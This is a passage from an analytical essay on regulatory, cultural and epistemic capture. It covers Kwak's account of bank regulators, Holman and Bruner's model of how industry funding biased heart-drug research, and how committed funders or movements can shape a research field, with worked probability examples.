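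Kwak thinks finance had every kind of status before the crisis. Bankers were very rich, films and novels had made them glamorous, and at the peak, financial firms hired 40% of the Princeton students who went straight into work. The industry also had several Nobel prize winners on its side. An official might have had to decide whether banks could use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed. The old rules treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The new models had little practical testing, but eminent economists endorsed them, and an official who couldn't follow the mathematics would have had to choose whom to trust.

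Status does not explain everything, though. In 2005 the finance scholar Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. The Fed's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary criticised him strongly, and policy did not change. Rajan had as much academic prestige as almost anyone in the room, so the Fed's officials would have found his warning harder to dismiss if they had simply followed prestige. It seems more likely that they gave weight to eminent people who already agreed with them.

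### Relationships

People also behave differently towards those they expect to see again. Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti found that a supermarket cashier's productivity depended on that of the colleagues immediately behind her, who could watch her work. The effect disappeared if her shifts rarely overlapped with theirs. Kwak infers that she cared what they thought of her only if she would meet them often. In a trust game among college students, how much money a recipient returned to the sender depended partly on how closely the two were connected.

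The cashiers were at least doing their ordinary jobs, but they worked harder when productive colleagues watched them, which suited their employer. A supervisor who wants to please a banker, by contrast, has to do her job less well. The studies show that being watched by familiar people changes behaviour, but not whether the desire for approval would outweigh a supervisor's duty.

Kwak's example from outside the agencies is Steve Randy Waldman, a blogger who attended a meeting with senior Treasury officials in November 2009. The officials gave their guests nothing more valuable than cookies, but Waldman wrote that he had "been corrupted, a little" because he left more sympathetic to them than when he arrived.

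Regulators see much less of consumer groups, which could in principle win their sympathy in the same way. Early in 2011 Gary Gensler, head of the agency that regulates derivatives, said that of 475 meetings in the previous five months, probably more than 90% were with larger institutions or corporations. Consumer groups had campaigned hard while Congress debated the new financial law, but they could not send people to the agencies month after month.

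Supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York may also have been culturally captured. ProMarket describes an internal report of 2009 by David Beim of Columbia University, in which several people said that supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference" and pursued problems less forcefully as a result. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed later dismissed, secretly recorded her colleagues. On one tape, her supervisor tries to talk her out of her finding that Goldman Sachs had no policy on conflicts of interest. The report and the tapes are evidence of deference, but supervisors could also defer because they are wary of accusing a powerful firm or worried about their careers.

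### Why the banks, and why then

Regulators have always had friends, group loyalties and a sense of who matters, so the three mechanisms can't explain the timing of deregulation on their own. Kwak argues that several changes made these mechanisms more powerful. Finance grew more complicated, so officials relied more on signals about whom to trust. Innovations such as complex derivatives raised questions that no existing law or precedent answered. Lobbying increased, and bankers' pay rose far above that of civil servants.

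He expects cultural capture to matter most where regulators resemble the people they oversee and mix with them socially, where the industry has prestige and an attractive social purpose, and where the issues are technical. In the interview with ProMarket, he added that capture is also more likely when the industry has no organised opponent, and agreed that the technology industry fits much of this description. Environmental regulators differ because many of them take the job to protect the environment, and large environmental groups argue against industry.

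Kwak also told ProMarket that cultural capture in finance had probably declined since the crash, which damaged the bankers' prestige. Policy became moderately tougher, but the crash also gave regulators strong new evidence that the old policies were dangerous. That evidence would have changed the minds even of officials who had never cared about prestige, so we can't tell from the change in policy whether the loss of prestige or the new evidence was at work.

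### Earlier names

Other writers described parts of this before Kwak. In 2003, the legal scholars Jon Hanson and David Yosifon used the term *deep capture* for powerful interests influencing how people think as well as what they do. They applied the idea to the whole of society, which makes it ambitious but very hard to test, because there is no one outside society to compare with.

Willem Buiter, a professor at the London School of Economics, accused the Federal Reserve of *cognitive regulatory capture* at its own Jackson Hole conference in August 2008. He meant that officials absorb the aims and outlook of the industry they regulate "as if by osmosis". In *Central banks and financial crises*, Buiter (2008) judged the Fed's performance worse than that of the European Central Bank and the Bank of England by a significant margin. In a passage quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Buiter Provokes Wrath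 at Jackson Hole* (2008), he argued that cognitive capture made the Fed prone to overreact to the financial sector's concerns.

Buiter's comparison is a rough attempt at a baseline, since the Fed was the only one of the three central banks that also supervised banks. But he also considered the Fed the least independent of the three, and named its fear of politicians as another cause of the overreaction. Three institutions are too few to separate the two causes. Alan Blinder, the economist who responded to the paper at the conference, was unpersuaded, and Buiter later called him "quite wrong".

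In 2010 the law professor Steven Davidoff used the term *social capture* for the influence of regulators' social networks on their decisions. He thought that regulators influenced in this way may still believe they are doing their best. In *information capture*, which Wendy Wagner described the same year, an industry floods an agency with complex material that the law requires the agency to consider. This could overwhelm even officials who have no friends in the industry.

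### The CHAIN review

In *Cultural capture among regulators*, Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie (2025) reviewed 39 studies of the subject. They found seven descriptions of cultural capture and ten proposed mechanisms, so researchers using the term were often studying slightly different things. Their review grouped the material under five concepts, abbreviated as CHAIN: closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks.

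Two of these, identities and networks, closely match Kwak's mechanisms. Status, another of his mechanisms, has no heading of its own in the review. Kwak treats avoidance only in passing, but the review includes it in its definition of cultural capture, as the marginalising of "alternative viewpoints".

Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie also developed 33 behavioural indicators so that investigators could look for the five concepts in regulators' behaviour. *Why Cultural Capture Demands a Rethink of Regulatory Basics* (Mishra, 2025) summarises a separate article in which Chesterfield describes such behaviour. Some supervisors start to call the firms they oversee "clients". Before 2008, Fed officials avoided information that contradicted their beliefs about housing bubbles, even when it came from colleagues, and saw themselves as the banks' partners in innovation.

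These examples differ in value as evidence. The word "client" may be just office jargon, and an official who uses it could still impose a heavy fine. Avoiding contrary information is more serious because it affects what an official can learn and therefore what she decides. Indicators can help establish whether a channel of influence exists, but an investigator who found all of them at an agency would still have to show that its decisions were worse as a result.

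### What if the regulators were rightly persuaded?

Regulators and bankers may agree because the bankers had the better argument. Companies often know more than anyone else about their products, and a regulator who learned nothing from them would be bad at her job. If every agreement with industry counted as capture, a regulator could prove her independence only by rejecting industry's arguments even when they were good.

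An invented example illustrates the difficulty. A supervisor thinks a bank's new risk model has a 50% chance of being sound, and a banker she knows vouches for it. She assumes he would always vouch for a sound model and would vouch for an unsound one a quarter of the time. Her confidence should then rise to 80%, which is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.125). She would have expected a stranger to vouch for an unsound model three-quarters of the time, so a stranger's endorsement would have raised her confidence only to 57%.

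Knowing the banker raises her estimate by 23 percentage points, to 80%. If he is as careful as she thinks, 80% is right and knowing him has helped her. If he is no more careful than the stranger, their friendship has biased her. She reasons the same way and is equally sincere in both cases, so asking about her motives would not reveal which is true. An investigator would have to check how often the models he vouched for later failed.

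*Cultural Capture of Competition Policy* (2022), an article about competition authorities in the United States and the European Union, uses "cultural capture" for cases where private-sector representatives have a "disproportionate" social influence on officials' views. This definition leaves room for honest persuasion, but somebody still has to decide how much influence is proportionate.

How officials treat their critics is some evidence of whether they were captured or rightly persuaded. A regulator who was rightly persuaded should be able to answer objections and should change her mind when the facts change. The Fed's response to Rajan looks poor by this standard, since he turned out to be largely right. But officials reject many warnings, and most are forgotten because nothing happened. Anyone who judges officials by the one warning that came true will overestimate how closed-minded they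 were.

Some rival explanations don't require any contact with bankers. Academic finance, at least in its popular versions, seemed to justify free financial markets. Think tanks and sympathetic media promoted the same view. From Ronald Reagan onwards, presidents appointed officials who favoured deregulation before they arrived in Washington. Kwak accepts all of this and claims only that cultural capture probably lent "a helping hand".

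In *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, Li (2023) suggests that the influence may begin earlier, when people decide what the public interest is. In her study of digital trade rules in international agreements, lobbyists took ideas that policymakers already held and extended them to digital trade. By the time officials built the result into their research and into law, there seemed to be a consensus, and the alternatives had disappeared from view. If she is right, officials can sincerely pursue the public interest as they understand it and still serve the industry. But the same account could describe any successful argument, unless the critic can name an alternative that officials had reason to consider and didn't.

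### Can anyone prove it?

Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture determined a regulator's decision. People have many reasons for their beliefs, and social influence works best for ideas that already have respectable arguments behind them. Researchers can separate motives in a laboratory by assigning people to groups at random, but they can't do this with a country's bank regulation.

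Kwak thinks this is no excuse for ignoring the problem, because a government that guards only against bribery leaves itself open to every other form of influence. That is a good reason for precautions but a weaker basis for accusations, since a mechanism that probably affects regulators in general may not have affected the decision in dispute. He also says we should not doubt that sophisticated interest groups deliberately pursue cultural capture wherever they can. This suspicion is reasonable, but he infers it from their interests rather than from evidence of what they did.

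Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture requires intent, so Kwak says that cultural capture does not always meet it. Heims and Moxon (2023), in *Mechanisms of regulatory capture*, would drop this requirement, because shared identities and networks can lead regulators to favour an industry that never set out to influence them.

A claim of cultural capture can be tested in a particular case by breaking it into steps, each of which needs evidence. Officials share the industry's frame of reference, so they stop questioning what the industry tells them. They then sideline anyone who is too critical, and finally base their decision on the industry's position, at the public's expense.

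Heims and Moxon applied this to the British regulator's handling of Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Politicians and journalists had quickly blamed capture. Heims and Moxon found elements of cultural capture, the revolving door and information overload, but none strong enough to explain why the regulator approved the drug and did not restrict it more. In *The limits of regulatory capture*, Heims (2025) traces British decisions on payment protection insurance, which was mis-sold on a huge scale, and argues that people invoke capture too easily to explain regulatory failure. These two British cases suggest that a close relationship between regulator and industry, followed by a disaster, is weak evidence of cultural capture, though they can't show how common it is.

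### Expertise that regulators and industry make together

In *Beyond regulatory capture*, Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg question whether regulators can always find independent experts to consult, as critics of close ties between regulators and industry usually assume. Industries such as oil production, aviation and nuclear power create risks that fall on many people and may not materialise for years, and the knowledge needed to regulate them often exists only inside the industry. They also argue that expertise carries values, depends on relationships and is created partly by political processes, whereas most studies of capture treat it as something acquired outside politics that could therefore be neutral.

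Their example is the standards that protect the US electric power grid from cyberattack. They analyze the history of these standards, and the continuing debate over them, as a negotiation between people with different ways of knowing and working. If regulators and companies have to develop expertise together, the public-interest baseline cannot be what experts would have said without the industry, because there might have been no experts without it.

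This is a serious problem for anyone who treats contact with industry as corrupting. But companies can dominate a joint effort as easily as they can dominate an agency, so a critic could still ask who took part, whose objections changed the result, and whether anyone spoke for the people who would bear the risk.

Most of Kwak's remedies would change who takes part in regulation. An agency could recruit from a wider range of backgrounds, or employ a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. A nongovernmental organisation could have full access to the regulatory process and the right to take violators to court. He does not propose to cut regulators off from industry, because the familiarity that biases them may also be how they learn what the companies are doing.

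## Epistemic capture by committed funders and movements

Writers who allege epistemic capture disagree about who the captors are. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for industry's influence over knowledge. It divides this into academic capture, in which companies shape research through funding, sponsorship and university partnerships, and media capture, in which companies sway journalists and public debate. It identifies the large AI companies as the captors and counts their tactics in 100 news articles.

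They credit their division between epistemic and regulatory capture to the legal scholar Sidney Shapiro, but Shapiro (2012) never uses the phrase "epistemic capture" in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*. He writes instead about information capture and deep capture, the older terms for industry's influence on what officials read and how people think. The newer label is a fair extension of his argument.

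Critics of effective altruism, and of Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety, allege capture by a donor or movement that sincerely holds a view and makes no profit from spreading it. Carpenter and Moss allow for captors other than industry, and so do other scholars. *The Anti-Capture Justification for Regulatory Review*, by the legal scholars Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz in The Regulatory Review, counts any organised interest group as a possible captor, and Shapiro's *Old and New Capture* lists "special interests" alongside regulated companies.

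Asking who gained money won't identify a captor that makes no profit. Such a captor may also treat evidence differently from how a company does. A tobacco company loses if researchers confirm that smoking kills, whatever its executives privately believe. A donor who fears a catastrophe should welcome evidence that it isn't coming, because she can then spend her money on something else. But she may be too attached to the belief to accept that evidence, and the people she pays may depend on the danger for their income.

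It is often hard to tell whether a funder acts from conviction or self-interest. Shapiro reports that the Olin Foundation, a conservative American funder, spent around $50 million on law and economics, a school of legal scholarship that judges laws by their economic effects. The foundation's executive director spoke of a "call to arms" in "defense of capitalism". The grants would have looked the same whether its backers hoped to profit from weaker regulation, which would make this indirect influence by industry, or simply believed in free markets, which would make it the work of a movement.

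### The epistemic ladder

Saltelli, Dankel and colleagues (2021), in *Science, the endless frontier of regulatory capture*, describe how industry lobbyists move from disputing evidence to changing what people count as evidence. They call this progression an "epistemic ladder" and illustrate it with five European cases.

| Rung | What the lobbyists try to do | Whose help they use | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
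| Epistemic | Discredit a finding, or influence the methods that produce findings | Specialised firms, captured journals | Neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides |
| Institutional | Discredit the bodies that produce evidence, or fill them with allies | Experts who can sit on ethics and advisory committees | EU science advice; ethics guidelines for AI; the Brussels Declaration on science in policymaking |
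| Political | Change the worldview in which evidence, or regulation itself, seems relevant or desirable | Intellectuals, policy brokers, online trolls and bots | The "innovation principle" in EU policy |

When the tobacco industry fought the evidence that second-hand smoke is harmful, it called research that suited it "sound science" and the rest "junk science". It also promoted "good epidemiological practices" under which studies would be unlikely to show that cigarettes are harmful. This is more ambitious than disputing a single study, because scientists who accept the standard will reject later studies without the industry's prompting.

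On the top rung, lobbyists can use people who don't know they are helping an industry. Saltelli and colleagues draw on a French book by two journalists and a sociologist that describes how companies enlisted well-meaning science bloggers and organisers of public science talks. These people thought they were defending reason against superstition, but ended up defending industry's position on herbicides or nuclear energy.

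Lobbyists have an advantage because officials need information. A legislator's aide who has to draft a policy may lack even the basic data, and a friendly lobbyist can supply it.

The ladder usefully describes what lobbyists attempt, but it does not show how often they succeed. Saltelli and colleagues chose the five cases as illustrations. Two of the five authors work for Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and two of the cases come from their own investigations. They did obtain official documents under freedom of information law, so readers can check part of the evidence.

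### Which rungs can a movement climb?

A drug company can withhold its own trial results, but campaigners rarely own data that nobody else has, so a movement is less able to influence experts by withholding evidence. It can still pay for research that uses a method it favours. The Olin Foundation's money helped more lawyers learn law and economics, which offered them a new way to judge legal rules.

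A movement can turn its beliefs into policy more easily when it has allies in government. In 1981 President Reagan ordered US agencies to weigh the costs of their regulations against the benefits, and gave the White House budget office the final say. *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State* (Bagley and Revesz, 2006) traces the design of this review to a belief that agencies will systematically regulate too much. A senior official at the budget office described the aim as a "rebuttable presumption against regulation". Presidents of both parties kept the basic arrangement, so the belief continued to influence policy long after Reagan left office.

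In 2001 the reviewing office asked the public to suggest rules to repeal or change. It received 71 suggestions, most of them from a single research centre headed by one of the office's former chiefs, and gave 23 of the 71 high priority. A small group with a settled view can evidently supply much of a government's agenda. But this is not purely a case of capture by a movement, because business also wanted fewer rules, and Bagley and Revesz mention industry pressure as well as ideology among the possible reasons for the office's narrow focus on cutting costs.

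The comparison with industry is less helpful on the top rung. Movements exist to change how people see the world, and most say so. Someone who persuades the public that animals matter morally changes which facts about farming seem relevant, but deceives nobody. Saltelli and colleagues object to companies that present a private interest as the cause of science. A movement that is open about its aims and funding does not do this, although it may still crowd out everyone who disagrees.

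### How a movement could shape a field

Suppose a rich donor is convinced that a solar storm will one day destroy the world's power grids and sets out to build a field of research on the danger. She can influence what the field believes without asking anyone to lie.

The funder's influence starts with who joins the field. She pays for doctorates and summer schools, and most of the applicants already worry about solar storms. She also influences which questions get studied. She offers grants to study how much damage a storm would do and how cities could prepare for it, but nobody applies to study whether the grids would survive, because she has no programme for that. A minister who read all the resulting papers would get a distorted picture, even if each one were careful and correct.

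If one donor pays for most of the jobs in a field, researchers have a reason to keep that donor interested. Chicago Booth's *Preventing Economists’ Capture* similarly argues that ordinary incentives can capture even well-intentioned regulators and academic economists. But the money might also let researchers say what they already wanted to say, so the direction of its effect depends on what they would have done without it.

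The field will also develop its own vocabulary. If specialists call their subject "grid collapse", anyone who uses the term has partly accepted that the grid would collapse. Shapiro's political example is the phrase "job-killing regulation", which contains a factual claim that he says has no empirical support.

Finally, dissent can put a researcher's job at risk. If she concludes that the grids would survive, she has argued that her own job is unnecessary, and the donor may politely decline to renew the grant. Others who notice may keep their doubts to themselves, and outsiders will take their silence for agreement.

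Most fields have these features to some extent, since all of them train people, choose questions and invent terms. The danger is greater when one donor pays for nearly everything. Shapiro's account of American foundations suggests that how the money is spent also matters. He writes that liberal foundations may have spent more in total than conservative ones, but they spent it on research into improving social programmes. Conservative funders paid for organisations that promoted a general view of government. By one estimate, right-wing think tanks received $295 million between 2003 and 2005, and left-wing ones $75 million.

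Shapiro concludes that organisation and money explain much of the conservatives' success in the contest of ideas, but his evidence is weaker than this conclusion requires. He admits that no authoritative spending totals exist, and many of his figures come from political strategists and advocacy groups. He also belongs to the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation. Most importantly, he cannot show what the public would have believed if both sides had spent the same.

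### Selection without persuasion

Selection can change the majority view in a field even if nobody changes their mind. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, 20 hold view A, and nobody new joins. In each round of hiring and grants, 90% of those who hold A keep their posts, compared with 60% of the rest.

| Round | Hold A | Do not hold A | Share holding A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 80 | 20% |
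| 1 | 18 | 48 | 27% |
| 2 | 16.2 | 28.8 | 36% |
| 3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 46% |
| 4 | 13.1 | 10.4 | 56% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of A's supporters to everyone else by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. After four rounds, A's supporters are a majority, although there are fewer of them than at the start. If the remaining researchers then trained successors who shared their views, and the field grew back to 100 people, about 56 would hold A. With a smaller advantage, such as survival rates of 90% and 80%, A's supporters would need twelve rounds to reach a majority.

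The remaining researchers could truthfully tell a journalist that money had not changed their opinions. But the figures don't prove that anything improper happened. The table would look the same if A were correct and its supporters kept their posts because their predictions came true. An investigator would have to find out why the other 70 or so people left.

### The heart drugs

In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) describe a case in which this kind of selection seems to have caused many deaths. In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that doctors might prevent heart attacks by suppressing arrhythmias, the irregular heartbeats that trigger most of them. He cautioned that most patients with arrhythmias needed no treatment and that the available drugs could make the condition worse, so researchers around Harvard tested the drugs by counting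 deaths.

Other cardiologists, including Joel Morganroth, measured only whether a drug suppressed the arrhythmia. This took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less. The method also made the drugs look good, so manufacturers funded the researchers who used it. When the manufacturers convened a conference on how the FDA should evaluate such drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. Researchers with other views attended but did not get to present them. By the mid-1980s even scientists without industry money were using the quicker method.

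In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. Estimates of the number killed run to tens of thousands or more. But Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after he began working with industry. The companies had chosen him for views he already held. Many industry-funded researchers also helped lead the trial.

Holman and Bruner built a computer model to check that selection could do this without any scientist being biased. In the model, 20 researchers choose between two options, such as giving a drug and withholding it. Withholding the drug succeeds 50% of the time, and giving it succeeds 45% of the time. Each researcher tries whichever option she currently thinks is better, then revises her beliefs by the rules of probability, using her own results and those of colleagues she is in contact with.

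The researchers differ in how many trials they run and in how they measure success, so some use methods that make the drug look better than it is. From time to time one of them leaves and a newcomer takes her place. The newcomer copies the methods of an existing researcher, and the chance of copying researcher *k* is

*E*<sub>k</sub> ÷ (the sum of *E* over all the existing researchers),

where *E* is the number of trials a researcher runs in each round. If 19 existing researchers run 75 trials each, every one of them has about a 5% chance of training the newcomer. If a company pays for 100 extra trials by one of them, her chance rises to more than 11%.

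In one set of simulations, the company funded anyone whose methods overstated the drug's success rate by more than three percentage points. The funding made the group less likely to settle on the better option, and larger sums made it less likely still. The company had no effect when all the researchers measured success in the same way, because it had nobody to favour. Holman and Bruner conclude that three conditions are enough to bias an honest community: its members start with different methods, it rewards productivity, and a funder can choose whom to support.

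They also added a public funder with no stake in the drug. This funder made matters worse if it gave money to the most productive researchers, since company money had already made the company's favourites more productive. It helped only when it ignored the trials the company had paid for. In the real case, many of the industry-funded cardiologists also held grants from the US National Institutes of Health. A second funder's support is therefore weak evidence that the first funder chose well if both judge researchers by the same publications.

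The model shows that this can happen, but not how often. Holman and Bruner also chose their historical case knowing that it had ended in disaster. Still, the mathematics also applies to funders who aren't seeking money. The donor who fears solar storms might prefer researchers who simulate the worst imaginable storm to those who tally the damage from past ones. Both methods are respectable, but her grants would spread the one she prefers through the field in the same way.

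### Did environmental groups capture the EPA?

*Dear RegBlog*, a post from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, complains that most people who write about capture treat industry as the only threat. It argues that environmental groups captured environmental policymaking under President Obama, and gives the Natural Resources Defense Council and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) as an example.

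Bagley and Revesz had already attacked a broader version of this claim, that groups devoted to health and safety often capture the agencies responsible for those areas and cause too much regulation. They argue that the usual theories of capture give at least as much reason to expect too little regulation. Advocates of the claim also cite studies in which many regulations do badly in cost-benefit analyses, but the two most important studies show only that agencies often fail to choose the rule with the greatest net benefit, and a rule can fall short by being too weak as well as too strict. Even if the EPA did favour regulation, other agencies, such as the Department of Energy, would probably lean against it.

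Bagley and Revesz's rebuttal removes the presumption that the EPA is captured. They do not deny that agencies sometimes regulate too much, and they do not claim that too little regulation is more common. Their rebuttal can't settle what happened under Obama, because he took office after they wrote it.

Some evidence counts against the charge that environmental groups have captured the EPA. Wendy Wagner and two colleagues, whose study Shapiro summarises, examined 39 EPA rules on hazardous air pollutants. Industry submitted 81% of the comments on an average rule. Before the agency published a proposal, it had about 84 informal contacts with industry per rule and fewer than one with public interest groups. Of the changes the EPA made to its proposals, 83% weakened them.

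These figures make it unlikely that environmental groups dominated what the agency heard about those rules. The groups could still have had influence in other ways, since a group whose allies already work at the agency has less need to write letters. The agency might also propose strict rules because it expects to have to weaken them. Shapiro acknowledges that other studies found no sign that industry's many comments produced weaker rules.

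Congress told the EPA to set air quality standards that protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, so an official who pursues that goal zealously may be doing what Congress asked. Zeal is evidence of capture only if an outside group has moved the agency beyond what the law and the science support.

Shapiro goes too far in the other direction. He would presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts the policies that regulated companies favour, arguing that Congress wanted as much protection as is reasonable. By that standard, an agency that always agreed with environmental groups would never be suspected of capture, even if its rules cost far more than they were worth.

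### A donor who turns out to be right

Suppose that in 1980 a foundation had agreed with Lown about the heart drugs and funded only researchers who shared his caution. Those researchers would have run more trials that counted deaths, trained more students and gained more influence. Cardiology would have come to distrust the drugs sooner, and many patients would have lived longer. The foundation would have used the same kind of selection as the drug companies. Holman and Bruner assume in their model that the company backs the worse option, and a funder who backed the better one would presumably help researchers find it.

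If "capture" covers any field that a committed funder has reshaped, it would cover this foundation too, and capture would sometimes be a good thing. If the word applies only when the funder is wrong, nobody can use it until the scientific question is settled, and by then it adds little. A better test is how the funder would respond to an unwelcome result. Winkle, one of the cardiologists whom the drug companies supported, found signs of deadly side effects and began to test the drugs more rigorously. The companies cancelled his contracts. Unlike the companies, which were paying for a particular result, a foundation that kept funding such a researcher would be paying to have the question investigated.

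However, a dominant donor can do harm even when she is right. Donors who back a neglected view and turn out to be wrong feel as sure at the time as those who turn out to be right. A field that depends on one such donor risks sharing her mistakes, and even if she is right about the main danger, nobody in the field may have a reason to check the details.

### A field that only believers would enter

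Few people devote their careers to a danger they consider imaginary, so a field can consist mostly of believers before any donor or movement influences it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 graduates think solar storms are a serious threat. If half of those 100 go to work on the problem, along with 1% of the other 900, the new field has 50 believers and nine sceptics. About 85% of its members then believe in a threat that 90% of the graduates dismiss.

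Most members of such a field believed the threat was real before they studied it, so their agreement is weak evidence both that the threat is real and that the field has been captured. There is also no obvious baseline for comparison, since the field would not exist without people who already held that belief.

An employer may have good reasons to prefer people who believe in its mission. In a draft paper, Bubb and Warren (2012) argue that bias among an agency's staff can reduce shirking, because people who care about the mission will work hard when nobody is checking. They argue that it also leads to larger swings in regulatory policy. A research field that hired only enthusiasts might similarly get more work done but make larger mistakes.

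A charge of capture would need evidence of what happened after people joined. For example, the nine sceptics might have found that nobody would fund their work, believers who changed their minds might have lost their jobs, or the donor might have refused to pay outside specialists, such as the engineers who run power grids, to look for errors in the field's main claims.

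## How to tell the three charges apart and test them

A hypothetical legislature is debating a bill on home batteries, the large units that store electricity from rooftop solar panels. Some engineers fear that the batteries will start to catch fire after ten or fifteen years. The bill would require a slow and expensive ageing test for every new model. Few of the legislators can judge the engineering, so they ask their science adviser, whose salary comes from a private foundation, much as in the fellowship programmes discussed later in connection with AI safety. They can't tell from her report alone whether anyone has captured her, or in which sense.

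### Three versions of one adviser

Suppose the foundation owns shares in the two largest battery makers, and the adviser says the test is unnecessary. The shares give the foundation a motive, but they don't prove the accusation. The accusation becomes much stronger if the foundation's director reads her drafts, asks her year after year to cut passages that would hurt the manufacturers, and hints that her contract depends on it. If the legislators follow her advice, and the test would have been worth its cost to the public, this is regulatory capture, and both she and the director know what is going on.

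Now suppose the foundation has sold its shares and the director never sees a draft. The adviser worked for ten years at one of the battery makers and still has dinner with her old colleagues. When she can't follow a paper on ageing batteries, she phones one of them. She again tells the legislators that the test is unnecessary, and she believes it. If her friends' outlook rather than the evidence persuaded her, this is cultural capture. The foundation's funding no longer matters, since she would say the same on a public salary. A journalist who searched the foundation's accounts would find nothing and might wrongly clear her.

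Finally, suppose the foundation never owned any shares and the adviser knows nobody in the industry. The foundation's founder lost his house to a battery fire and is convinced that thousands more will burn. He interviewed six engineers and hired one who had already published warnings about old batteries. She tells the legislators to pass the bill. Nobody has ever asked her to change her advice, because the founder had already influenced it by choosing her. If the other five candidates would have given the same advice, his choice made no difference and the charge of epistemic capture fails. If all five would have called the test a waste of money, the legislators don't know that they heard from the only candidate who supported it.

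Engstrom (2013) notes that some scholars distinguish "materialist" from "non-materialist" capture. This distinction separates the adviser who fears for her contract from the other two, but it puts an adviser who trusts her friends in the industry in the same category as one whom a campaigner hired to fight the industry.

| | Regulatory capture | Cultural capture | Epistemic capture |
|---|---|---|---|
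| Captor | The regulated industry, or its owners | The social circle that the adviser shares with the industry | A funder or movement committed to a conclusion |
| Channel | Pay, job offers, threats | Friendship, group loyalty, status | Choice of people and research questions |
| Motive | Profit | Often none, though an industry may exploit the friendships | Conviction |
| Does the captive know? | Usually | Rarely | Rarely, and she may have held the view before anyone paid her |
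| Predicted advice | Whatever pays the industry: weak rules, or rules that burden new rivals | Lenient towards familiar firms | Whatever the cause requires, even if it costs the industry money |
| Evidence that would refute the charge | Her advice repeatedly costs the industry money, and her pay continues | She judges her friends' firm as strictly as firms where she knows nobody | Specialists with other backers give the same advice, or the funder keeps paying people who disagree |
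| Remedy | A public salary, a ban on shareholdings | Recruits from other backgrounds, an official critic | Several funders, money for sceptics |

A remedy aimed at the wrong kind of capture will not work. Banning shareholdings would do nothing about the Friday dinners, and a rule against hiring people with friends in the industry would not have stopped the founder whose house burned down. Moss and Carpenter list broader safeguards already used in American government, such as judicial review, public comment periods and press scrutiny. Most of these suit agencies better than advisers, because a court can strike down an agency's rule but has no such power over an adviser's briefing.

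Tai (2025) argues from a mathematical model that stronger ethics rules may do more than transparency, another popular remedy, when an agency is at risk of capture. In the model, secrecy can also have an innocent reason. Sometimes a company holds the key information, and an agency's staff can get better information from it than elected leaders could. An agency that keeps those leaders from receiving or acting on information from the company may look captured, even though the arrangement protects the leaders from capture. Tai applies the model to the FDA's drug approvals. A model can show only that this is possible, but the possibility is a reason not to treat secrecy as proof of capture.

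### When two charges predict opposite advice

A foundation that wants its battery shares to rise should prefer an adviser who opposes the test, while a founder who fears fires should prefer one who supports it, whatever it costs the manufacturers. A critic who says that both the industry and a movement have captured the same adviser therefore has to explain which of them got its way. If she recommends a test that costs the manufacturers $200 million a year, that counts against the claim that they control her.

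The recommendation alone doesn't show whose influence was at work, because an industry can also profit from strict rules. If the two largest manufacturers already own testing laboratories and their smaller rivals don't, the shareholding foundation might want the test as much as the founder does. The details of the proposal might show more. Suppose the adviser also proposes to exempt every model already on sale, most of which come from the two large firms. It is hard to see why someone who feared fires would want that exemption.

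Cultural capture probably leads to weak rules more often than to rules that keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss reason that nearly every firm gains from lighter regulation, so the whole industry can repeat one message, whereas barriers to competitors help some firms and hurt others. This is a plausible guess, though an adviser whose friends all work at one large manufacturer might well absorb that company's view of its upstart rivals and favour rules that keep them out.

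Some donors own shares and also believe in a cause. Their most informative decisions are those where their financial interests conflict with their convictions. If the founder stood to lose $50 million from the bill but kept paying an adviser who supported it, that would be fairly good evidence of his sincerity. His support for a bill that also made him richer would be very weak evidence.

### Looking for evidence that could go either way

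Researchers have sometimes found records that could distinguish capture from rival explanations. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission decided not to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting. The economist Thomas Hazlett cited this as a model case of capture, in which established broadcasters kept out competitors. If he was right, broadcasters should have opposed expansion. According to Wallach, David Moss and Jonathan Decker found in the historical record that broadcasters were split, and that some were expansion's strongest supporters. Much of the opposition came from engineers worried about interference, manufacturers worried that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs who wanted the frequencies.

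Critics of American mine safety regulation similarly say that mining companies dominate the regulator, which neglects prevention until an accident makes the news. In another chapter that Wallach reviews, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer argue that the agency is responding to elected politicians, and favours the industry more under Republican administrations. If the companies simply controlled the agency, a change of president should make little difference. But the companies may also have helped to elect the president, in which case the suspicion of capture falls on the White House instead of the agency.

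Researchers can also test a channel across many cases. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) studied the comments that interest groups sent to US agencies between 2000 and 2016. They used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much of each comment's wording reappeared in the final rule, and combined this with data on registered lobbyists. They found no evidence that lobbying success was connected to the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the interests that lobby it. Matching text would miss lobbyists who persuaded an agency to drop a proposal or who made their case in person. Still, the result weakens any accusation that rests only on somebody's previous job.

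Scheffler argues in *Failure to Capture* that the academic literature gives little guidance on how far businesses get the rules they want. Without knowing roughly how much influence industry usually has, it is hard to tell whether a particular adviser's record is unusual.

### What a warning is worth

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that old batteries are a serious fire risk. Independent experts would warn about the batteries 90% of the time if the risk were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. Experts whom the anxious founder had selected would warn 90% of the time either way. After hearing a warning, the legislator's belief that the risk is real should be

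(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × *f*),

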